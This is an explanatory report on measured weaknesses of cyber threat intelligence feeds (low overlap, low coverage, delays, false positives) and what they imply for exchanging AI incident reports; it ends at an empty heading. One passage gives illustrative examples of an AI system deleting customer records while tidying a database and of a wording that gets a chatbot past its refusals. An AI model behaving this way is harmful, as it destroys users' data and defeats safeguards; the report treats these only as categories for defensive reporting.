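# What measured failures of cyber threat intelligence sharing predict for AI incident exchange

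## What is shared about cyberattacks and AI incidents, and how sharing is measured

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers and their tools that others can use to defend themselves. Companies, governments and volunteers have exchanged it for decades, most often as lists of internet addresses, domain names and malicious files. Researchers who measured these lists found that they rarely overlap, miss most threats, often arrive late and include some harmless items. Governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now exchange, or plan to exchange, accounts of people using AI systems to do harm and of AI systems causing harm themselves. The older measurements may help predict how well that will work, but only where the two kinds of exchange share the features that produced those results.

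### Why defenders share

A single organisation sees only a small fraction of the threats in circulation, and picking out the relevant signals takes resources and expertise (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020, *A different cup of TI?*, where "TI" is short for threat intelligence). A company's firewall logs record the machines that tried to guess its own passwords, and its spam filter holds the fraudulent emails that its own staff received. Attackers often use the same servers and malicious software against many victims, so evidence from the first victim may protect the next. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the aim as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". It also gives a scenario in which a retailer loses millions of card numbers and does not disclose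 how the thieves got in, and within weeks the same method works against several other retailers.

Suppose an accountant at a manufacturing firm opens an email attachment and unknowingly installs malicious software. Every few minutes, the software connects to a server that the attacker uses to send it commands. The firm's security team notices the connections in its network logs and extracts the server's internet address. The address is an indicator, a single observable sign of an attack that the firm can share. Domain names and hashes of malicious files can also be indicators. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents.

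The team next has to work out how useful the address would be to others. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, warns that an indicator without context is not much use. Recipients want to know what role the address played in the attack, when it was last seen in use and how long it is likely to stay dangerous. The team adds these details, marks how widely recipients may share the information, and sends it to the operator of a feed, a regularly updated list of indicators. The team can send it by email or in a standard format such as STIX, which the recipient's software can process directly.

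An engineering company subscribes to the feed. Its software checks that the file is genuine, ranks the address by how much the company trusts the source, and adds it to the firewall's block list. Two days later, one of the company's employees opens the same attachment. The malicious software tries to reach its server, the firewall blocks the connection, and the security team gets an alert identifying the computer to clean.

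Some recipients would not have blocked the address. Johnson and colleagues observe that some organisations accept occasional interruptions to legitimate traffic for the sake of security, while others care so much about keeping their services running that they would only monitor the connection. The address must also come off the list once the attacker abandons the server, because the hosting provider may then assign it to a legitimate customer. The entry would then be a false positive, meaning an item on a threat list that is harmless or that nobody can block without harming legitimate users. An address that many customers of a cloud service share can be a false positive from the start, even if one of them is a criminal.

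### Where the information comes from and what it describes

The engineering company could have obtained the address from an open, paid or member-only source. Open sources are public and free, and are typically plain lists of indicators. Paid sources come from commercial vendors, which do their own research and often have monitoring equipment inside their clients' networks. Member-only sources are shared within a trusted group, without payment for the exchange itself. Some of these groups are informal networks of people who know each other, while others are formal, such as an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. The categories overlap slightly, since some ISACs also sell feeds, as Paine notes. In a 2019 survey of 1,908 security and computing professionals in North America and Britain, cited by Bouwman and colleagues,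 44 per cent said their organisation's main source was a paid one.

Attackers can also read an open list and move to a new server as soon as the old one appears on it. Commercial vendors vet their customers partly to prevent this.

Besides indicators, defenders exchange descriptions of how an attacker works, known as tactics, techniques and procedures. Paine gives the example of APT33, a state-sponsored hacking group. It sends selected people documents that imitate legitimate publications, in some cases tricks them into giving up their passwords, and then plants a script in the victim's mail account that runs when the mail program next opens. A defender who knows this can watch for the method whichever server the group uses.

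Practitioners depict the trade-off between the two kinds of information as a "pyramid of pain". File hashes are at the bottom. A hash identifies one file almost without error, but an attacker can defeat it with a trivial change to the program. Internet addresses and domain names are a little higher because they take somewhat more effort to replace. Tactics, techniques and procedures are at the top because an attacker can change them only by devising a new way of working. They stay useful for longer, but they match more innocent activity and require trained analysts to apply them. They are also harder to measure than addresses, which can be compared exactly, because two analysts may describe the same technique in quite different words. This is one reason most measurements of threat intelligence concern indicators.

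### Six measures of a feed

The measures below largely follow the formal definitions in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues. Let A and B be the sets of items in two feeds, and T the set of all real threats of the kind the feeds are meant to list. Then |A| is the number of items in A, and A∩B is the set of items in both A and B.

- Volume is |A|, the number of different items that appear in the feed during the period of measurement.
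- Overlap of A in B is |A∩B|/|A|, the share of A's items that also appear in B.
- Exclusive contribution of A is the share of its items that appear in no other feed in the comparison. With other feeds B, C and so on, it is |A \ (B ∪ C ∪ …)|/|A|, where the backslash means "leaving out everything in".
- Latency of an item in A is the time at which it appears in A minus the time of its first known appearance anywhere. For a whole feed, researchers usually give the median.
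- Accuracy is |A∩T|/|A|, the share of A's items that are real threats. The rest are false positives.
- Coverage is |A∩T|/|T|, the share of all real threats that A contains.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Exactly 50 internet addresses carry out attacks in one week, and somebody has the complete list. Feeds A and B contain ten addresses each. Nine of A's addresses and seven of B's are on the list. The feeds share exactly two addresses, both on the list. The first enters A on Monday and B on Wednesday. The second enters B on Tuesday and A on Friday.

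| Measure | Feed A | Feed B | Requires the list of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10 | 10 | No |
| Overlap with the other feed | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% | No |
| Exclusive contribution | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% | No |
| Median latency, relative to the faster feed | 1.5 days | 1 day | No |
| Accuracy | 9/10 = 90% | 7/10 = 70% | Yes |
| Coverage | 9/50 = 18% | 7/50 = 14% | Yes |

A defender who uses both feeds gets 14 of the 50 attacking addresses, or 28 per cent, along with all four harmless ones.

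Overlap depends on direction. If B held 200 addresses and still shared only two with A, the overlap of A in B would remain 20 per cent, but the overlap of B in A would fall to 1 per cent. Exclusive contribution depends on which feeds are compared. If a third feed contained three of A's eight unshared addresses, A's figure would drop from 80 to 50 per cent. The latency figures are the weakest in the table. They cover only two of the 18 addresses, because latency can't be calculated for an address that appears in only one feed, and they measure delay from the first listing. If the first shared address had been attacking people since the previous Friday, A would still get a latency of zero, although its warning came three days late.

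Anyone who holds both feeds can count the matches between them, but measuring accuracy and coverage requires ground truth, an independent record of what really happened. For most threats, no such record exists. Li and colleagues know of no way to establish one for internet addresses at any reasonable scale, so they calculate upper bounds. To bound accuracy, they assemble items that certainly do not belong on a threat list, such as the addresses of popular websites, and count how many a feed contains. A researcher who recognised only one of B's three harmless addresses could conclude that B's accuracy was at most 90 per cent, although the true figure is 70. To bound coverage, they divide the size of the feed by the number of known threats. For A, that gives 10/50, or 20 per cent, slightly above the true 18 per cent because it includes the harmless address.

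In *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis*, Metcalf and Spring are even more sceptical, arguing that any baseline is just another list, compiled with a particular detection method from a particular vantage point (the networks, customers or services from which an organisation can observe threats). A coverage figure is therefore only as reliable as the baseline used to calculate it. Overlap avoids this problem and researchers have reported it far more widely, but it is difficult to interpret.

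### Two readings of low overlap

Staff at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, found that the overlap between lists of abusive domains was consistently below five per cent. ICANN (2023) took this as a reason to combine lists, because the strengths of one often make up for the weaknesses of another. In *How Choice of Reputation Blocklists Affects DNS Abuse Metrics*, ICANN scientist Hernandez Ganan (2025) described the same lack of overlap as a source of blind spots.

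Metcalf and Spring make the fullest case that variety among lists is useful. They compared 18 lists of domain names and 67 lists of internet addresses between March 2013 and June 2014. By a simple count, 96 per cent of the domain names and 82 per cent of the addresses appeared on only one list. The figure for addresses may be too low, because internet addresses pass from one machine to another and two lists can match by accident. When the researchers counted matches as duplicates only if one list regularly followed the other, the unique share of addresses rose to 95 per cent. They explain the variety by proposing that each list tracks a certain kind of malicious behaviour, with a certain detection strategy, from a certain vantage point, and that list makers spread across these possibilities as species spread across ecological niches. The resulting advice is to obtain and evaluate as many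 lists as possible.

Bouwman and colleagues read low overlap as a sign of poor coverage, because if each of two vendors lists items that the other lacks, each is missing something. How well this inference holds depends on whether the vendors were looking for the same thing. Suppose that the invented feeds A and B were both meant to list all 50 attacking addresses. Their coverage is then poor, at 18 and 14 per cent. Suppose instead that A lists only machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, and B only machines that send spam. Nine scanners and seven spam senders exist that week, and two machines do both. Each feed then contains every threat it was meant to contain, so its coverage is 100 per cent, although the overlap is 20 per cent in both cases.

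Low overlap is therefore strong evidence of poor coverage only when the sources claim to track the same threats, which is why Bouwman and colleagues compared two vendors' listings for the same named attackers. Even then, low overlap can reflect both variety among the sources and poor coverage by each. Li and colleagues suggest three causes that may operate at once. There are so many malicious addresses and files that any source can only sample them, different collection methods pick up different parts, and attackers do not target everyone equally. In all three cases, a second source adds a lot because the first missed so much. Metcalf and Spring doubt that even all their lists together are complete, given how few of them overlap.

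### Reports about AI, and when a finding carries over

An AI misuse report describes people using an AI system to do harm. For example, a developer might report that a group of scammers used its chatbot to write to their victims. An AI failure report describes an AI system behaving in a harmful or unintended way, as when a company discloses that an AI program it had asked to tidy a database deleted customer records. A flaw report describes a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it already has. A researcher might tell a developer, for instance, that a certain wording gets its chatbot to give instructions it should refuse. In this report, AI incident exchange means any arrangement by which AI developers, governments or researchers pass misuse or failure reports to one another.

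Few of these reports look like a list of internet addresses, so a percentage from a study of threat feeds does not directly measure them. A finding from cybersecurity applies to AI incident exchange only if its cause is also present there. Metcalf and Spring reasoned this way about their own result, expecting equally low overlap wherever defenders respond mainly by blocking indicators that somebody has already identified and attackers can replace those indicators at almost no cost. They therefore predicted it for the signatures that antivirus programs use to recognise malicious files.

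The same test can distinguish between AI reports. A misuse report that lists the swindlers' accounts would meet both conditions if other companies used it mainly to block those accounts and the swindlers could open new ones for almost nothing. The report about the deleted customer records would meet neither, because it gives other companies nothing to block and no attacker is changing identifiers to avoid being blocked.

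## What 55 threat feeds contained and missed

Li and colleagues applied the measures defined above to 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, downloaded hourly between December 2017 and July 2018. Most items appeared in only one feed. The feeds of scanning machines together contained fewer than 2% of the scanners active at the time, and more than two thirds of the address feeds listed at least one address that could not have been in two-way contact with anyone. Earlier and later studies also found low overlap, but they differ considerably on coverage and delay, partly because they looked at different kinds of threat.

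### How the researchers made the feeds comparable

Just under half of the 55 feeds came through a commercial aggregator, which collects over a hundred public and private sources and adds its own data. A few came from Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies and organisations exchanged threat data. The team also subscribed to a paid service that rates the reputation of internet addresses, and downloaded well-known public lists such as Badips. Some high-priced vendors are absent because their feeds cost too much or came with restrictions on publication. The number 47 slightly overstates the variety, because the researchers counted the reputation service as five feeds, one for each kind of threat it lists.

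Some feeds are snapshots, which list the addresses that the provider considers dangerous at that moment. Others are event logs, which record that an address attacked somebody on a certain day. Subscribers to these must decide when an entry has gone stale. To compare the two, Li and colleagues treated every address in an event feed as valid for 30 days, a period that several snapshot feeds already used and that event feeds commonly offer as an option. This rule changes how many addresses a feed seems to hold on a given day, but it should barely affect the totals over nearly eight months, which the overlap figures are based on.

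They then sorted the address feeds into six categories so that they could compare each feed with others described as tracking the same thing. No standard scheme existed, so they relied on the labels that providers attached to each address or, failing that, on the provider's description of the feed. For instance, they put one list under password guessing because its website described it as a record of login attempts against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up only to attract attackers.

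### Most items appeared in one feed only

| Category | What the listed machines do | Feeds | Addresses in smallest and largest feed | Share of addresses in one feed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Search the internet for open or vulnerable machines | 9 | 1,572 and 425,967 | 73% |
| Password guessing | Try many passwords in order to log in | 9 | 10,142 and 542,167 | 88% |
| Malware | Distribute malicious software or send it commands | 11 | 185 and 234,470 | over 97% |
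| Exploitation | Attack software weaknesses from a distance | 5 | 737 and 305,020 | over 97% |
| Botnet | Belong to a network of hijacked machines | 8 | 2,600 and 180,034 | over 97% |
| Spam | Send unwanted email | 5 | 11,292 and 543,583 | over 97% |

Feeds of scanners and password guessers overlapped most, probably because those machines try so many targets that several observers notice them. Of the password-guessing addresses, 23 per cent also appeared in a scanning feed. In the other four categories, more than three quarters of feed pairs shared less than one per cent of their addresses.

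For malware, the pooled figure of over 97 per cent almost entirely reflects two of the eleven feeds, which hold about 98 per cent of the entries in that category. The smaller feeds overlapped much more. In the median malware feed, 61 per cent of the addresses were unique. In one list of ransomware servers only 7 per cent were, so a defender who already had the other ten feeds would have gained almost nothing from it.

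Few feeds were closely related. The largest password-guessing feed contained 93 per cent of the addresses in one of the small feeds, and had listed 88 per cent of the shared addresses first. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the small feed's addresses were copied from the large one or collected independently, so agreement between two feeds may not be confirmation.

File hashes overlapped even less than addresses. In six of the eight hash feeds, more than 95 per cent of the entries were unique. Some of this is harmless, since feeds devoted to different families of malicious software should not match. But the Facebook feed was general, and with 944,257 hashes it was more than 20 times the size of the next largest. Even so, over 99.99 per cent of its entries appeared in none of the other seven feeds.

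The team checked a random sample of 80,000 of Facebook's hashes against VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus programs. Twelve per cent had been flagged as malicious by at least one program. VirusTotal had records of another 51 per cent, but no program had flagged them, and it had no record of the remaining 37 per cent. (The paper's text gives 37 per cent as the share that antivirus programs detected, but its results table shows that this is the share missing from VirusTotal.) In the second-largest hash feed, antivirus programs had flagged 99.9 per cent.

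The researchers lean towards the explanation that Facebook and its partners face threats that antivirus companies rarely meet, such as malicious browser extensions aimed at Facebook users. Another possible explanation is that most of what the partners exchanged was harmless. Only about 0.1 per cent of the hashes matched registries of known legitimate software, but the great majority of the files still have no verdict either way.

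### The telescope test

To estimate coverage, the researchers needed a list of threats that did not come from a feed. For scanning, they got one from a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses that almost nobody uses. Legitimate users have little reason to contact it because it offers no services, so anything that tries many of its addresses in quick succession is probably scanning the internet indiscriminately. The telescope, at the University of California, San Diego, covers more than 16 million addresses, or one in every 256 IPv4 addresses, the type the feeds list.

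Li and colleagues counted a machine as a scanner if it contacted 25 different telescope addresses within five minutes using the same port and protocol (in effect, looking for the same service). A scanner that picks targets at random hits the telescope about once in 256 attempts, so it would need roughly 6,400 attempts in five minutes to qualify. The count therefore misses slow or selective scanners, which makes it an easier test for the feeds than a complete census would be.

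From January to March 2018, the telescope recorded scanning from 20,674,149 addresses. The nine scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses over those months, including 363,799 that the telescope also recorded. Together, the feeds therefore covered 1.7 per cent of the scanning addresses the telescope recorded.

Errors in the feeds explain very little of this low coverage. About 85 per cent of the listed addresses appeared in the telescope's data, and the rest may include scanners that never touched it. The feeds listed too few addresses. Even if every entry had been a confirmed scanner, coverage would have been only 2.1 per cent.

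Even among the busiest scanners, those that probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day, the feeds' overall coverage was only around 10 per cent. Coverage rose with the size of the scanner, and the paper's graph suggests that some feeds did considerably better against the very largest. Small feeds matched the telescope less often than big feeds did, so they did not make up for their size by concentrating on the busiest scanners.

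The count of 20.7 million is probably higher than the number of machines. Metcalf and Spring had warned that internet providers reassign addresses, so one infected router may appear under many addresses in three months. A feed that caught the router once would be counted as listing only one of them. The missed addresses still matter to a defender who blocks individual addresses, because the router gets through from any address that is not on the list.

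The team also used the telescope to measure the feeds' delays independently. The median delay after an address first appeared in the telescope's data was between one and three days for most scanning feeds, and almost nine days for the slowest. Large feeds were not reliably faster than small ones. Every scanning feed listed more than 2 per cent of its addresses before the telescope detected them, and two feeds, one of them from Facebook's platform, listed over 10 per cent of theirs first.

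For file hashes, the researchers measured delay from the file's first upload to VirusTotal. Three feeds had a median delay of zero. In the slowest feed, a quarter of the hashes arrived at least 1,680 days, or more than four and a half years, after the first upload.

### Entries that had to be wrong

The researchers first looked for unroutable addresses to put a bound on the feeds' accuracy. Data packets reach an address only if some network announces a route to it, and the team counted an address as unroutable if no network had announced one during the week before the address entered the feed. An attacker can forge such an address as the sender of a single packet but can't use it to guess passwords, because that requires receiving replies, and replies sent to an unroutable address never reach the attacker.

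Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one unroutable address, and in 13 of them more than one per cent of entries were unroutable. The share was 78.7 per cent in the paid reputation service's spam feed, far higher than in any other.

The feed's high unroutable rate may well be deliberate. Some anti-spam lists include whole ranges of addresses that criminals are known to own or operate, whether or not they are in use, so that the block is already in place when the spam starts. Li and colleagues consider this the likely explanation, although the provider does not document it. Two other results in their paper are consistent with it. The feed's unroutable rate was 59.3 per cent two years earlier, as one would expect from a lasting policy. The feed also contained no reserved addresses, which internet standards set aside for private networks and testing, while the same company's other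 four feeds all did. If the provider had been careless with the spam feed, it would probably have let some of those in too.

The team also checked the feeds for popular websites. They took the 12,009 domains that stayed among the 25,000 most visited throughout the study, and collected the addresses of their web, mail and name servers. These addresses appeared in 21 feeds. One malware list included GitHub, where programmers store and share code, another included the file-sharing service Dropbox, and a password-guessing list included Microsoft's search engine Bing. No feed contained more than 291 such addresses, and the large feeds had hundreds of thousands of entries, so the mistakes were a small share of the total. But if a company blocks listed addresses automatically, a single mistake can cut its staff off from a service they use every day. Addresses that many websites share carry a similar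 risk.

### Earlier and later measurements

Li and colleagues also had data from 43 of the same address feeds for January to August 2016, so they could check whether their results depended on the period. The sizes of the feeds had changed greatly by 2018. One scanning feed was adding addresses at more than 14 times its earlier rate, and several others had shrunk by over 90 per cent. But the relationships between feeds had hardly changed, since more than 90 per cent of addresses in 2016 also appeared in only one feed, and the feeds that were quick in 2018 had been quick in 2016. Quality control was slightly worse in 2018, when unroutable addresses were more common.

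Metcalf and Spring had already found low overlap across 85 lists between 2013 and 2014. Such comparisons could understate overlap, because a single internet address can host thousands of malicious domain names, and two lists that each contain a different half of them would appear to have nothing in common although they track the same server. To test for this, the researchers replaced each address on their lists for 2012 with all the domain names hosted there and compared the lists again. Of the resulting 212 million domain names, 77 per cent still appeared on only one list. They found just one clear case of two lists that had looked different but covered the same machines. They designed the method to err towards finding matches, so the low overlap does not seem to result from how researchers count.

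Recent studies of other material support the same conclusion, though most are narrower. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that extracts indicators from social media posts in several languages. Each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the system's indicators. When an indicator did appear in both, the system had it first in only 18.7 per cent of cases, which suggests that the public feeds missed material more often than they were late with it. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three lists of domain names with a week of lookups by users of a research and education network in June 2025. Two of the lists had no matching lookups in common, but one covered phishing and scams and the other malicious software, so this is weak evidence about how well either list covered its own category.

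The evidence on delay is less consistent. *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds* (Griffioen, Booij and Doerr, 2020) followed 17 open feeds for 14 months and seven more for seven months, and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. A later dissertation, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022), put the average at 21 days, compared with one to three days in the telescope comparison. The two results are not directly comparable, because the telescope comparison timed only scanners, which many observers can detect within hours. A server that quietly controls a few hundred infected computers takes much longer to detect. This suggests that one to three days is closer to the best case than to the norm.

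Griffioen and colleagues also found that many open feeds were biased towards certain countries. A feed with respectable average coverage could therefore be nearly useless to an organisation whose attackers operate from other countries.

### Is scanning a fair test?

Machines that scan the whole internet are among the least alarming entries on a threat list. Li and colleagues acknowledge this with an example: the address of a machine that probes everybody for decades-old weaknesses is worth less than the address of one that searches a particular industry for weaknesses with no fix yet. Providers might sensibly leave out most of the 20.7 million scanners and focus on criminals who do more damage. If so, the feeds' 1.7 per cent coverage of scanners would reveal little about how well they deal with serious threats.

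Feeds that miss 98 per cent of scanners may still cover some serious threats better. Targeted attacks are harder to notice, since they may touch only a handful of victims, while scanners contact everyone. But providers may try harder to find serious threats, and some are few enough to investigate one at a time. An analyst can do that for a few hundred command servers, but not for 20 million scanners.

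Measurements of other threats at least partly support the objection. In 2007, according to Li and colleagues, Ramachandran and colleagues found that spam blacklists missed 35 per cent of the addresses that sent mail to two spam traps, and that 20 per cent of the spammers remained unlisted after 30 days. These are poor results for anyone relying on the lists, but 65 per cent coverage is far higher than 1.7 per cent.

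The most direct recent test concerns botnets of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices. *BotScan* (2026) describes a method of finding the servers behind such botnets by probing the internet, which turned up 382 live malicious addresses. At least one of the security companies whose verdicts VirusTotal collects had flagged 300 of them, or 79 per cent. URLhaus, a public list of addresses that distribute malicious software, contained 70 per cent. IBM's X-Force rated only 21 per cent as malicious and the other 302 as benign.

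The VirusTotal figure is more than 40 times as high as the telescope test's, and it is the fairest comparison because both pool many sources. It may somewhat overstate the sources' coverage, because probing finds servers that behave in ways the researchers already know how to recognise, and security companies are likely to know those servers too. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that feeds contain only a percent or two of threats in general. Coverage also varied strikingly between sources, and a customer who relied on X-Force alone would have received a clean verdict on four out of five of these servers.

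Attacks that target a particular kind of organisation may be harder to cover than botnets. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) compared types of freely available sources. Public reports from large security companies had the highest coverage, at 29.6 per cent, while alerts from US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, had 27.8 per cent.

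Threat feeds were slow even for more serious threats. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recorded when 16 open and commercial providers published addresses and domain names connected with attacks on six critical software weaknesses from 2023. The first indicators appeared between two and 30 days after each weakness was publicly announced. The longest delay, 30 days, was for MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send large files. The providers then published 44 per cent of the 149 addresses they would eventually list, and five days later they had published 98 per cent.

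This is a small study, with 300 indicators in all, and most of its authors work for a security company that could not name the providers it compared. It measures delay from the public announcement, so the true delay was longer when attackers exploited a weakness before then. Because the full set consists of whatever the 16 providers eventually published, the study can show how late they were but not how much they missed.

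The objection is therefore right about the 1.7 per cent figure, which covers only indiscriminate scanners and should not be used to represent threat intelligence as a whole. The broader finding still holds, because individual sources contained between about a fifth and four fifths of the more serious threats that researchers have measured, often days or weeks late.

### What produced these results

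Different vantage points explain much of the low overlap between feeds. Feeds from Facebook's platform listed an unusually large share of their items before either the telescope or VirusTotal had them, which suggests that Facebook and its partners attract attackers of their own. Facebook's enormous hash feed shows that size did not make up for vantage point. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from vantage point and how much from detection methods. Metcalf and Spring argue that two lists can be meaningfully compared only if they share two of three things: the behaviour they track, the detection method and the vantage point. Sorting feeds into categories holds only the behaviour constant, and most providers keep their methods secret so that attackers cannot learn to avoid them.

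Most indicators are short-lived, which lowers coverage and makes late entries less useful. In 37 of the 47 address feeds, more than 80 per cent of the addresses entered the list once and never returned. Of the botnet feeds that the team could compare with their 2016 versions, only the paid service's shared any addresses with its earlier version. Attackers can easily switch to new addresses, so providers are always sampling from a changing set, and an entry that arrives three weeks late may describe a machine that is no longer harmful. Command servers are a partial exception. In three malware feeds, over 40 per cent of the 2018 entries had already been there in 2016. Either those servers were still active after two years, or nobody had removed them from the feeds.

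Weak checking accounts for many of the false positives. A few lines of code can filter out reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet, yet 12 feeds listed them, including four from the paid service. Old entries are another problem. Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014) examined 15 public malware blacklists and four from antivirus companies, and found many parked domains, which are registered names that host only placeholder pages or advertising. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Digital Hygiene using Historical DNS Data* (2021) looked at over 300,000 domain names that a filtering service had taken largely from open feeds, and judged most of them benign. Vague labels make it harder for recipients to check entries themselves. Many entries in the 2018 feeds were marked only "malicious" or "suspicious", with no indication of what the machine had done.

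The lack of ground truth allows the other problems to persist. If subscribers could see that one feed contained 70 per cent of the relevant threats and another 20 per cent, they would drop the worse one, and its provider would have to improve or lose money. Subscribers can't see this, and the obvious substitutes don't work. Li and colleagues found that bigger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate, and that feeds that did well on one measure did not necessarily do well on others. They suggest that a company could record all the traffic on its own network, work out afterwards which incidents were real, and score its feeds against that record. The result would apply only to that network, and producing it would require much of the investigation that the company had subscribed to the feeds to avoid.

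## What two leading commercial vendors delivered

The comparison of 55 feeds left out the most expensive vendors, which should be the most likely to do better. These vendors charge hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and employ analysts to investigate particular attackers. Bouwman and colleagues compared two of them and found that even when both vendors tracked the same attackers, they listed almost entirely different indicators. The customers interviewed for the study worried much more about false alarms than about missed threats, and few had tried to measure either.

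### How an intern got the data

The vendors' licences forbid customers to share the data with anyone, including researchers, so the team placed one of its members as an intern in an organisation that already subscribed to both vendors. The intern analysed the data on the organisation's premises and gave the other researchers only aggregate results. In return, the team agreed not to name the organisation or the vendors, and it published some figures as ranges so that readers could not identify the vendors.

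The data covered January 2013 to December 2018 and contained 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators (internet addresses, domain names and file hashes). Each vendor sold five to ten packages on subjects such as cybercrime or the financial industry. The organisation took three to five from each, on the same subjects. The researchers used only the indicators that came with reports, and left out one vendor's separate bulk feed because the other vendor had no equivalent.

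Bouwman and colleagues collected 38 prices from published purchasing schedules and by asking for quotes, because none of the vendors they looked at advertised prices. Vendors that produce their own intelligence charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, while companies that mainly combine other people's feeds charged $30,000 to $100,000. These figures are only rough guides, since one customer had negotiated a price down to a tenth of what the vendor first asked. Besides indicators and reports, subscribers could typically send the vendor's analysts about ten questions a year.

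### The same attackers under different names

Each vendor has its own names for attackers, so the same group may be Deep Panda in one report and APT19 in another. To match the names, the researchers used a public table, maintained by the security researcher Florian Roth, that lists different vendors' names for what is believed to be the same group. The vendors had attached a group's name to 60 per cent of their indicators, and the researchers matched about 30 per cent of all indicators to a group in Roth's table. Both vendors had indicators for 22 of the groups.

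For each group, they calculated the share of the two vendors' combined indicators that both vendors had listed. They treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, compared with 30 days in the study of 55 feeds, to avoid understating the overlap. The average overlap was still only 2.8 per cent for addresses, 4.0 per cent for domain names and 2.5 per cent for file hashes. Most of the matches came from a few groups, and the highest overlap for any group was 21 per cent, for addresses.

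These percentages are lower than they would be under the earlier definition of overlap, because they divide by the combined list instead of one source's list. If each vendor lists 100 addresses for a group and they share eight, the overlap is 8 per cent under the earlier definition. The combined list has 192 different addresses, so the overlap as calculated here is 4.2 per cent. When one list is much longer than the other, the combined figure can also be low even if a fairly large share of the shorter list appears in the longer one.

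Mistakes in the table of names could also have lowered the overlap, because the researchers would then have compared lists about different attackers. Such mistakes are common enough to take seriously. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) used eight published mappings to sort 3,287 attacker names into 977 clusters of supposed synonyms. The largest cluster contained 520 names, and the paper found that false equivalences in the mappings had made some clusters too big. Shared tools also cause confusion. Analysts at first attributed all attacks that used a program called Winnti to a single group, and later discovered that several groups used it.

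However, Bouwman and colleagues also made a broader comparison that did not depend on names. They found 44 indicators that both vendors had published over five months in the second half of 2018, which was 13.0 per cent of the first vendor's set and 1.3 per cent of the second's. Overlap with four open feeds was below one per cent. The vendors had little in common even when no names were matched, so errors in Roth's table can't be the main explanation.

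The result also seems to hold for other vendors. *Looking under the Streetlights* (Egbers, 2021), a thesis by one of the first study's co-authors, compared five high-end vendors and found that none had more than 7 per cent of its indicators in common with another. The exact percentages are less reliable than those from the first study because the vendors' data files were incomplete. Egbers used software to extract some indicators from the text of the reports, and it may have picked up harmless items.

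When both vendors listed the same item, the slower one was usually more than a month behind. The first vendor was ahead in 16 cases, by 45 days on average, and the second vendor was ahead in the other 28. They almost never published an item within a week of each other. The paper gives the period for this comparison as 2013 to 2018, but 16 and 28 add up to the 44 items from the five-month comparison, so the delays may come from those five months. If they do, delays longer than that could not have shown up, and the true average is probably higher. The average also covers only the few items that reached both vendors, and customers of one vendor never received most of what the other had found.

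### Estimating what both vendors missed

The 44 shared items also allow a rough estimate of how much neither vendor saw. The estimate is this report's own, not Bouwman and colleagues'. It uses capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. In *Fishing for phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied the same method to two sources of reports of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or other company to steal passwords.

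Here the first vendor's items play the part of the marked fish:

- The first vendor's set contained 44 / 0.130, or about 340 items.
- The second vendor's set contained 44 / 0.013, or about 3,400 items.
- The second vendor had found 13 per cent of the first vendor's items. If it had also found 13 per cent of everything else, the whole population was 3,400 / 0.13, or about 26,000 items.
- Together the vendors had 340 + 3,400 − 44, or about 3,700 different items, which is 14 per cent of 26,000.

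With only 44 matches, chance alone could put the population anywhere between about 19,000 and 33,000, and the joint share between 11 and 19 per cent. The population is only what the vendors might have listed under these subjects in those five months, not everything malicious on the internet. The items were probably all internet addresses, since the open feeds in the same comparison contained nothing else.

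The estimate assumes that both vendors sampled independently from one population, which is probably not quite true. Vendors may specialise, for example because one has more clients in Asia and the other more in Europe. If half of each vendor's items come from places the other does not watch, all 44 matches come from the remaining 170 and 1,700 items, which implies a population of about 6,500 in the places both watch. Together the vendors would have seen 28 per cent of it. For that share to reach half, nearly three quarters of each vendor's items would have to come from places the other did not watch. The overlap gives no information about how much a vendor missed in places that only it watched.

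Copying has the opposite effect. If one vendor had copied 22 of the 44 items from the other, only 22 would be independent discoveries, the population would be about 50,000, and the vendors' joint share of it would fall to around 7 per cent. Some copying is plausible because the practitioner's guide *Actionable Intelligence* warns that vendors have sharing agreements and that customers may pay for the same information twice. But a vendor copying its rival's feed would hardly need a month, so copying probably accounts for few of these matches.

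The estimate also assumes that every item is equally easy to find, but some attacks are much easier to find than others. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared the victims that the security company Netscout and four academic observatories recorded for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic. Netscout's data overlapped by 2 to 6 per cent with each observatory's, but by 20 per cent with the small set of victims that all four observatories had seen. If the 44 shared items were also easier to find than most, the two vendors missed more of the hard-to-find items than the estimate implies.

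Counting individual addresses may make the vendors look worse than they are, because one attacker can use many addresses, and two vendors that list different addresses for the same operation have both detected it. Weaver and Collins dealt with this problem by grouping related phishing attempts into scams and counting blocks of neighbouring addresses. The 14 per cent figure therefore suggests that the vendors probably missed most of the relevant addresses, but it does not measure how many attacks they missed.

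### What customers paid for

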